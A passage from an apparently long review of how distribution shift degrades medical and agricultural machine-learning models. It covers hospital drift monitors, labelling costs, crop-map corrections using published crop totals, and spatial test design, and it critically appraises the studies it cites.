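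Finding out which shifts were harmful required outcome labels. Losses in some patient groups could easily have gone unnoticed in an overall figure. When a network trained at community hospitals was used at academic ones, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. But for the younger group, the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 0.26. That measure averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, and it also falls when deaths become rarer, even if the model ranks patients just as well. After the changes in blood testing, the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP change also lowered the AUC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

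The team then tried to improve the model at each hospital. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Pretraining only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at the community sites, but the standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.04, so the larger gain could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the last layer by hospital type helped at six of the seven hospitals. But adding community patients steadily worsened results at academic hospitals, and the model did best at one hospital when the team left out another hospital's records.

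Subasri and colleagues ran the detector every day from March 2019 to August 2020 and retrained the network after an alarm. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version tested 1,000 cases at a time, required a p-value below 0.01, and retrained on patients from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the network overfit and forget what it had learned from earlier patients.

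The team reports that these updates raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUC of 0.56 at most, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. A misprint seems more likely than an effect of this size. It is more credible that the updates improved the AUC by some amount, although the team appears to have chosen the best settings on the same period in which it measured the gain.

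Subasri and colleagues call the pipeline "label-agnostic", but that describes only the detector:

| Step | Outcome labels needed |
|---|---|
| Train the network | From the source |
| Detect a shift | None from the target |
| Decide whether the shift is harmful | From the target |
| Fine-tune for a hospital | From the target |
| Retrain after an alarm | From the target, for the previous 60 days |
| Choose the settings for retraining | From the target |

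### An alarm without a fall in AUC

At a three-site hospital system near Toronto, a data monitor and a measure of performance gave different results during the pandemic. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020, using a network that checks for 14 findings. Their monitor ran an MMD test on the network's outputs combined with 512 features from a second network that compresses images. Each test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them.

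The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay, but the AUC averaged over the findings hardly changed. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for changes in the data. However, a hospital mainly wants to know whether its model still works, and by the AUC it did. In that sense, the alarm resembles those that Badea and colleagues produced by changing a network's features without changing its predictions.

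However, the steady AUC is limited reassurance. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure whether the network recognised the new disease. Averages also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for some findings changed more.

A data alarm can be useful even to a hospital that regularly collects labels. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model each month on a fixed mix of 90 men and 10 women. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients then change to 10% men and 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%. The data alarm would prompt the hospital to redraw its sample or reweight the results.

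The monitor was much more sensitive to some groups than others. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected the change when the team replaced 5% of the recent images with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, the team had to replace 30%. This may be partly because only 6% of patients were in the younger group, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share. But rarity does not explain every difference, because the monitor detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, who were less common. Extra men were even harder to detect. The team had to replace 40% of the images when each sample had 4,000, and with 500 the monitor missed even larger changes. Koch and colleagues had similar trouble detecting a shift to women in retinal images.

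A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one needs months. The small department therefore has to choose between frequent tests that miss most changes and sensitive tests that come late.

### A change in record-keeping

Changes within a hospital over time can affect a model's performance as much as moving the model to another hospital. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several long studies. In one, models that predict acute kidney injury ranked patients by risk about equally well over nine years, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. In another, models that predict hospital mortality in Maryland remained useful for more than a year after training and then declined gradually.

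A new coding system can have a more abrupt effect. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 in the public MIMIC-IV database. For each year, they trained models to predict death in hospital from age, sex, ethnic group, and diagnosis and procedure codes. They then tested every model on every year.

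Models did well on other years from their own period, early or late, and worse on years from the other period. The split between the periods coincides with the move in 2015 from ICD-9, which has about 13,000 codes, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000. The team had already grouped both sets of codes into common chapters, but some procedures and diagnoses fall under different chapters in ICD-10. The death rate stayed stable. The change in coding is an acquisition shift, since the hospital began to record the same illnesses differently.

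Fernández-Narro and colleagues also compared the yearly distributions of the inputs, which required neither a model nor outcome labels. The comparison split the years into two groups at nearly the same point as model performance did. They used Fisher's exact test to check whether the two groupings matched, and nearly all the p-values were 0.02 or 0.03. They conclude that changes in the data can serve as an early indicator of changes in performance.

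The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The test treats the twelve years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other. If two series of twelve years each broke once at a random point, the breaks would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. MIMIC-IV also disguises admission dates, so a case may be in the wrong year, although the team reached the same conclusions with three-year groups. The study does document one large change well, and its cause is known. Hospitals know in advance when they will switch coding systems, so the planned date would have given earlier warning than any monitor.

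### Labels that medicine itself distorts

A larger sample does not solve some problems with medical labels. One arises when doctors act on a model's predictions. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of returning to hospital, and extra care halves their risk. Only 20 return, so the model looks wrong, although it was right about what would have happened without the extra care. If the team recalibrates the model on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a 20% chance. A hospital that offers extra care only above 30% will then stop offering it to them.

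*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists such feedback loops among the causes of concept shift. Random sampling makes an error estimate valid under any ordinary shift, but it does not help here because the outcomes, though correct, do not measure what the doctor wants to know.

Other labels are stand-ins for a diagnosis. Kore and colleagues used software to extract theirs from radiology reports. If radiologists begin to word their reports differently, the software may make more mistakes, which would lower the measured accuracy of an unchanged model. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, and 30-day readmission in place of a 90-day outcome. These stand-ins are cheaper or arrive sooner, but their relation to the real outcome can change. Even expert labels may follow different standards at different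 sites, as in Yang and colleagues' gait study.

Dividing a labeled sample into subgroups soon leaves too few cases to measure a model's performance in each one. In MIMIC-IV, 2.9% of the admissions ended in death, so 1,000 random labels would include just one or two deaths from a group that makes up 5% of admissions. Small hospitals have this problem even across all their patients, as in Brown and colleagues' study. Pooling data from several hospitals would help, but privacy rules often prevent it.

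### Monitoring without moving patient data

A federated monitor processes data inside each hospital and shares only summary results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. To simulate live use, the researchers ran 898 existing chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through two commercial products. Results reached the shared dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. The study did not measure whether either product's findings were correct. The team includes staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

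FAMOS has three monitors. The first checks for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898 at the first trust, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. This count means little because Luis and colleagues set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, which would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection.

The second monitor tracks how often a product reports each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. It raises an alarm when the odds of a finding appear to have doubled or halved. It raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Each chart had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and the team did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the alarms may be due to chance.

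The third monitor measures how often doctors and radiographers agree with the product. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected its output on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed near 72% at the first trust. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, although no single reader's record crossed the alarm limit. The readers may have learned when the product was reliable, or they may have become less careful, and the study has no independent labels to show which. The same uncertainty affects any hospital that treats its doctors' corrections as labels. If the doctors start accepting more of the output, measured accuracy rises even though the model hasn't changed.

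The study lost much of its data because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the team extracted the second trust's data too late. The results for unusual images and for rates of findings therefore come from the first trust alone. A hospital investigating an incident two months after it happened would have lost the same evidence.

### The case for formal tests, and their cost

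Hospitals often monitor models through occasional manual checks. Dolin and colleagues argue that they should use hypothesis tests with known error rates instead. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If it finds a shift, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor also does. Finally, the hospital looks for the patient groups for which performance has fallen most. The first stage includes a test on labelled cases, which can reveal a pure concept shift.

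The main burden is labeling. Suppose a model was right 85% of the time at the source, the hospital tolerates a drop of up to 5 percentage points, and the true accuracy has fallen to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the drop exceeds the tolerance, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital needs about 420 random labels, even if it knows the source accuracy exactly. Running the same test on each of ten patient groups takes about 4,200 labels, and more if the hospital corrects for testing ten times.

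A hospital with 20 labels would detect the fall in accuracy to 75% only about one time in ten, so the absence of an alarm would be very little evidence that the model was still accurate. A cautious hospital could instead treat the model as unacceptable until the labels show that its accuracy is above 80%. If the true accuracy is still 85%, the hospital would need about 370 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 80%.

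Dolin and colleagues accept that a hospital cannot at the same time have few false alarms, quick detection, a small labelling budget and detailed results for subgroups. They recommend making these trade-offs openly and in advance. Their proposal covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, not systems that generate text.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software used as a medical device reportedly already calls for prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also treats monitoring after deployment as a central part of its framework for managing AI risk. But Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Guan and colleagues report that the FDA's list included 1,016 AI-enabled devices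 by March 2025.

According to Subasri and colleagues, current regulation does not clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation. Dolin and colleagues object to continuous updating because regulators expect reproducible versions, and a model that changes with every batch of patients is hard to audit. Retraining only after an alarm, as in the Toronto study, would at least produce separate versions that a hospital could test before use and withdraw if they failed.

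## Evidence from farms and satellite crop maps

Several things change at once when a crop model is used in a new region, as they do when a medical model is used at a new hospital. Farmers grow crops in different proportions, and climate shifts their planting and harvest dates. Soil, fertiliser and crop variety affect how green a field looks from above. *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in lighting, camera angle and sensor.

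Many governments publish how much of each crop a district grows, even where nobody has recorded what grows in each field. A crop-mapping team can therefore look up the class proportions that a hospital would have to estimate.

### Correcting a map with published crop totals

*Two Shifts for Crop Mapping* (Kluger, Wang and Lobell, 2021) uses these totals to correct for changes in both the crop mix and how crops look. For the crop mix, it rescales the model's probabilities with the usual label-shift correction. But the same crop often looks different in the two regions. In the French department of Tarn, for example, maize, sunflower, barley and wheat tend to look greener than in neighbouring Aude.

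An analyst could compare the average features of the two regions and subtract the difference, but part of that difference comes from the crop mix. To separate the two, Kluger and colleagues assume that the average features of crop k in region r are a sum:

μ(r, k) = α(r) + β(k)

Here β(k) depends only on the crop, and α(r) moves every crop in the region by the same amount. They set α to zero at the source, so β(k) is the average over labelled source fields of crop k. At the target, they calculate

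α(r) = average features of all target fields − Σ over crops k of p(r, k) · β(k)

where p(r, k) is the crop's published share. The sum is the average that the target would have if only the crop mix had changed. The remainder is the estimated feature shift, which the team subtracts from every target field before running the model.

Suppose a greenness index averages 6 for maize and 4 for wheat at the source, where each crop covers half the fields, so the overall average is 5. At the target, the overall average is 4.9, and official statistics put maize at 20%. The new crop mix alone would give 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so the regional shift is 4.9 − 4.4 = +0.5. Comparing the overall averages would give −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Errors in the statistics also affect the estimate. If they had wrongly put maize at 30%, the estimated shift would be +0.3.

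Kluger and colleagues tested the method on 52,641 fields in the Occitanie region of southern France. They summarised a year of satellite readings for each field as 70 features describing the seasonal curve of each colour band and of a greenness index. Their main classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which compares a field with the average features of each crop. They trained it on one department and tested it on the other twelve, using eleven departments in turn for training.

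Together, the two corrections reduced misclassifications by an average of 21.9% (range 2.8% to 42.2%). Accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points, 2.0 of which came from adding the feature correction. Models trained on each target department's own labels were still 4.3 points more accurate on average. With a random forest, the corrections raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

They repeated the test in three regions of western Kenya, where fields are small and farmers often grow several crops together. The accuracies below follow from the reported reductions in error:

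| Training region | Fall in misclassifications | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busia | 6.6% | 62% | 65% |
| Bungoma | 28.4% | 38% | 55% |
| Siaya | 42.7% | 29% | 59% |

The Kenyan gains are larger but less convincing. Kluger and colleagues found no official crop totals for that year, so they calculated the regional proportions from the field labels. A real mapping team would have less accurate figures. Even after correction, the model trained in Bungoma was hardly better than labelling every field as maize. The correction raised the share of maize it identified correctly from 43% to 77%, but lowered the share for beans from 23% to 6% and for sweet potatoes from 58% to 27%.

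The additive assumption fails when a region affects some crops more than others, for example if farmers there irrigate maize but not wheat. It can also fail when every crop is late by the same number of days. The 70 features include pairs of cosine and sine terms, and a delay rotates each pair instead of adding a constant to it. A 30-day delay rotates the annual pair by about 30 degrees, which moves a crop with a large seasonal swing further than one with a small swing.

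Kluger and colleagues could not fit a separate shift for each crop, because the unlabelled target fields give only one average per feature. A few labelled fields of each main crop could show whether the shifts are roughly equal across crops. The method also needs a full year of images and that year's crop totals, so it suits maps of past seasons better than maps made while crops are growing.

A team that can choose where to collect its labels should probably choose a district with a varied crop mix. In the French tests, accuracy after correction tended to be higher when the training department had more even crop proportions.

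### A pretrained model on three continents

Some newer crop models learn general features from large archives of unlabelled satellite images before developers fine-tune them on labelled fields. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one of them, Prithvi-EO-2.0, works in new regions. NASA and IBM built the model, which has 600 million parameters. Its released crop version was trained on about 5,000 American samples and uses images from three dates to assign 13 classes of crop and land cover. The team ran this version unchanged on 37 scenes in 12 countries and compared the results with existing regional maps.

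| Region | Scenes | Accuracy | Average F1 across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 65% | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 46% | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 40% | 0.25 |

The model's accuracy is higher in Canada than in Europe, but its F1 is lower, because a few types of land cover dominate the Canadian scenes and the model mostly missed the rarer crops. The reference maps also contain errors. The European map is reported to be about 80% accurate, so even a perfect model would disagree with it on roughly a fifth of the land, which is far too little to explain a score of 40%.

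Kolluru and colleagues then tested the effect of timing. At eight sites, they compared images from the local growing season with images of the same place taken largely outside it. Four of the sites show the range of results:

| Site | Accuracy, in season | Accuracy, off season | Confidence, in season | Confidence, off season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% | 36% | 85% | 76% |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% | 10% | 78% | 57% |
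| Giurgiu, Romania | 43% | 19% | 62% | 61% |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56% | 53% | 59% | 56% |

F1 fell most for crops, because the model distinguishes them by how they change over the season. Their F1 scores dropped to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values, while classes such as water and forest kept at least two thirds of theirs. At Kearney, estimating accuracy from average confidence would have given 76% for a map that was 36% correct. Subtracting the model's in-season overconfidence would not have helped, because there was almost none to subtract.

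The team recommends a different measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the model's average prediction over 20 runs with random parts of its final layers switched off. This entropy rose off season at all eight sites, but average confidence also fell at all eight, though often only slightly. Kearney's off-season entropy (0.76) was still lower than the in-season entropy at six of the other seven sites, so no single alarm level would work everywhere. Users without a well-timed run for comparison would do better to check their image dates against the local planting calendar. A two-sample test, like those that Almansour and Tonguz ran on aerial scenes, could show that the images differ but not that their dates are wrong.

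Kolluru and colleagues conclude that mistimed images explain much of the fall in accuracy between continents. The experiment shows that mistiming can cause losses of that size, but it doesn't establish that mistiming caused the fall between continents. Even with well-timed images, the model classified only 43% of the Romanian scene correctly.

Two changes improved accuracy without retraining. The first was spacing images 45 to 90 days apart, which gave the best accuracy, about 11 points higher than gaps under 30 days. The second was merging three pairs of often-confused classes, which raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points. However, merging classes can never lower accuracy, and the merged map no longer separates forest from wetland or alfalfa from fallow land.

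### How many labels a new region needs

In *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that about 3,000 samples per class were enough to train a new model from scratch to separate corn, soybeans and everything else with over 90% accuracy, in one area of 185 by 170 km in the US Corn Belt. Kolluru and colleagues cite this paper for their claim that correcting a transferred crop model typically takes about 3,000 labelled samples per class in the new region. For 13 classes, that would be 39,000 samples, more than most surveys could collect. But Long and colleagues did not find that a transferred model needs as many samples as a new one.

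Transfer experiments suggest that the need for labels depends mainly on how different the new region is. A model trained at one Corn Belt site was 92.1% accurate at a similar site with no local labels, while a model trained on 9,000 local labels reached 95.2%. In Vojvodina, Serbia, where the average farm covers only 3.6 hectares, the transferred model scored 74.8%. Fine-tuning it with 4,000 local samples, a quarter of them for validation, raised this only to 76.1%.

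A random forest trained from scratch on 9,000 Serbian samples reached 85.5%, but its map was fragmented and missed much of the cropland. The 13,000 Serbian samples came from only 2,000 parcels, so the score may be inflated if samples from the same parcel appeared in both the training and the test data.

Long and colleagues also tried aligning source and target features without target labels. At a moderately different American site, this greatly improved corn detection, which had often been below 50%, but worsened results for the mixed "other" class. In Serbia, it lowered overall accuracy.

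*PLANTEUR* includes tests with far fewer labels, such as training on 10 labelled pixels for each of eight classes, or 80 in all. Classifiers built on OlmoEarth, a pretrained satellite model, scored about 22 out of 100 on mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area. Models without such pretraining did little better than labelling everything as background. Pretraining therefore makes it possible to learn something from 80 pixels, but the resulting map is poor. Using 25 pixels per class gave no improvement. Training a simple linear classifier on OlmoEarth's features worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

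Easier tasks need less local data. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) describes an earlier project that mapped cropland in Togo in under ten days, with little or no existing field data for the region. But separating cropland from other land is much simpler than telling maize from sorghum.

These results don't show that 3,000 labels per class are generally needed, or that a few dozen are enough for a good crop map. A team can measure its own needs by setting aside randomly chosen fields for testing, then adding training labels in batches until the test score levels off.

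### From laboratory leaves to an orchard

Plant-disease models often learn from photographs of single leaves against a plain background. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) reports that a model trained on PlantVillage, a large collection of this kind, had a disease F1 of 99% on similar images and 13% on field photographs from the PlantDoc collection. A model trained on the field photographs scored 34% on PlantVillage. The background may be one cause. *TinyCNN* (2026) found that when a network failed on field images, the areas that most influenced its predictions had moved off the leaf.

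Adding field images to the training data helps a great deal. In *AgriPath* (2026), networks trained only on laboratory images had field F1 scores below 7 out of 100, while those trained on both laboratory and field images scored about 70 to 75.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) measured how much performance networks lost in a commercial orchard and how much they recovered. The source data were 1,366 peach leaves from public collections, with six types of damage. The target data were 180 photographs from the orchard, covering four classes. Of 14 networks, 12 did worse in the orchard, and the average F1 across classes fell by 0.21, or about a quarter.

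Retraining only the final classifier on orchard images was not enough for nearly all the networks. Fine-tuning all the weights worked much better, and the best network reached 94.59% accuracy and an F1 of 0.93. That accuracy matches 35 correct answers out of 37, which suggests a very small test set. With 37 images, the 95% interval would run from 82% to 99%. The test images also came from the same orchard as the tuning images, so the result does not show how well the network would work on other farms.

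### Maize yields in five African countries

Predicting a field's yield is harder than identifying its crop. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) used 6,404 maize yield observations from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania to compare ordinary satellite and rainfall measurements with features from an earlier Prithvi model and from a network trained on everyday photographs. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test fields' average yield.

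R² was between 0.17 and 0.30 when Adjei split the fields at random, but between −0.09 and −0.03 when the models made predictions for a country they had not trained on. Prithvi's features gave no meaningful advantage.

Adjei describes the random-split scores as within-country performance, but each split mixed fields from all five countries. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. Predicting each field's yield from its country's average alone would score about 0.27, so the best model, at 0.30, may have done little more than identify each field's country. Testing on a country left out of training removes that advantage. The 0.27 score also means that a ministry with a reliable national average could get most of the random-split performance without satellite images.

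Adjei attributes the failure to label shift because the countries with the most unusual yields were the hardest to predict. But label shift may be only part of the explanation. If fertiliser or better seed gives Rwandan farmers more grain from fields that look the same in the images, then p(y | x) has changed too, and correcting the distribution of yields would not be enough.

The test put Prithvi at a disadvantage in some ways. Adjei did not fine-tune the model and gave it one combined image per season, though it was designed for images from several dates. The Nigerian yields were district statistics instead of field measurements, but excluding Nigeria did not make R² positive.

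### Why neighbouring fields make a poor test

A random split usually places test fields close to training fields. Neighbouring fields share weather and soil, and often planting dates, so a test field may have a near-duplicate in the training data. A model could then score well by copying the label of the most similar nearby field, which it could not do in a district with no labelled fields.

The size of the effect varies. For 849 crop samples in the Indian state of Punjab, *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026) reports 78.8% accuracy with a random split and 75.4% when the training and test samples came from separate areas. In *Fields of The World* (2024), a study of field boundary detection, models did no better on test patches next to training patches than on isolated ones in any country. But the isolated patches were still close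 to the training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about how models perform in a new region.

Separating training and test samples within one county is not enough to test whether a classifier transfers to another. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026), crop classifiers scored higher when the training and test blocks lay in the same county than when the test covered a whole unseen county, although the two tests used different sets of classes. In the unseen counties, a classifier using ordinary spectral features labelled 57% of winter wheat as soybeans.

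Some statisticians rightly object that spatially separating training and test samples makes a map look worse than it is when the labelled fields are a random sample of the region to be mapped, because most unlabelled fields then have a labelled one nearby. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reproduces a simulation in which spatial separation severely overstated the map's error in this case. It recommends making the test about as hard as the real task. One method, available in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), chooses splits so that the distances between test and training points match those between the places to be mapped and the labelled fields.

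A model that will be used in another region should be tested on whole regions left out of training, as Kluger and colleagues did with French departments. Likewise, a model that will be used in another season should be tested on seasons left out of training. At one of Long and colleagues' Corn Belt sites, a cool, wet spring and a late drought delayed crop growth in 2022, and models trained on 2023 data were less accurate on 2022 images of the same site. Training on 2021 and 2023 together made the drop in accuracy smaller.
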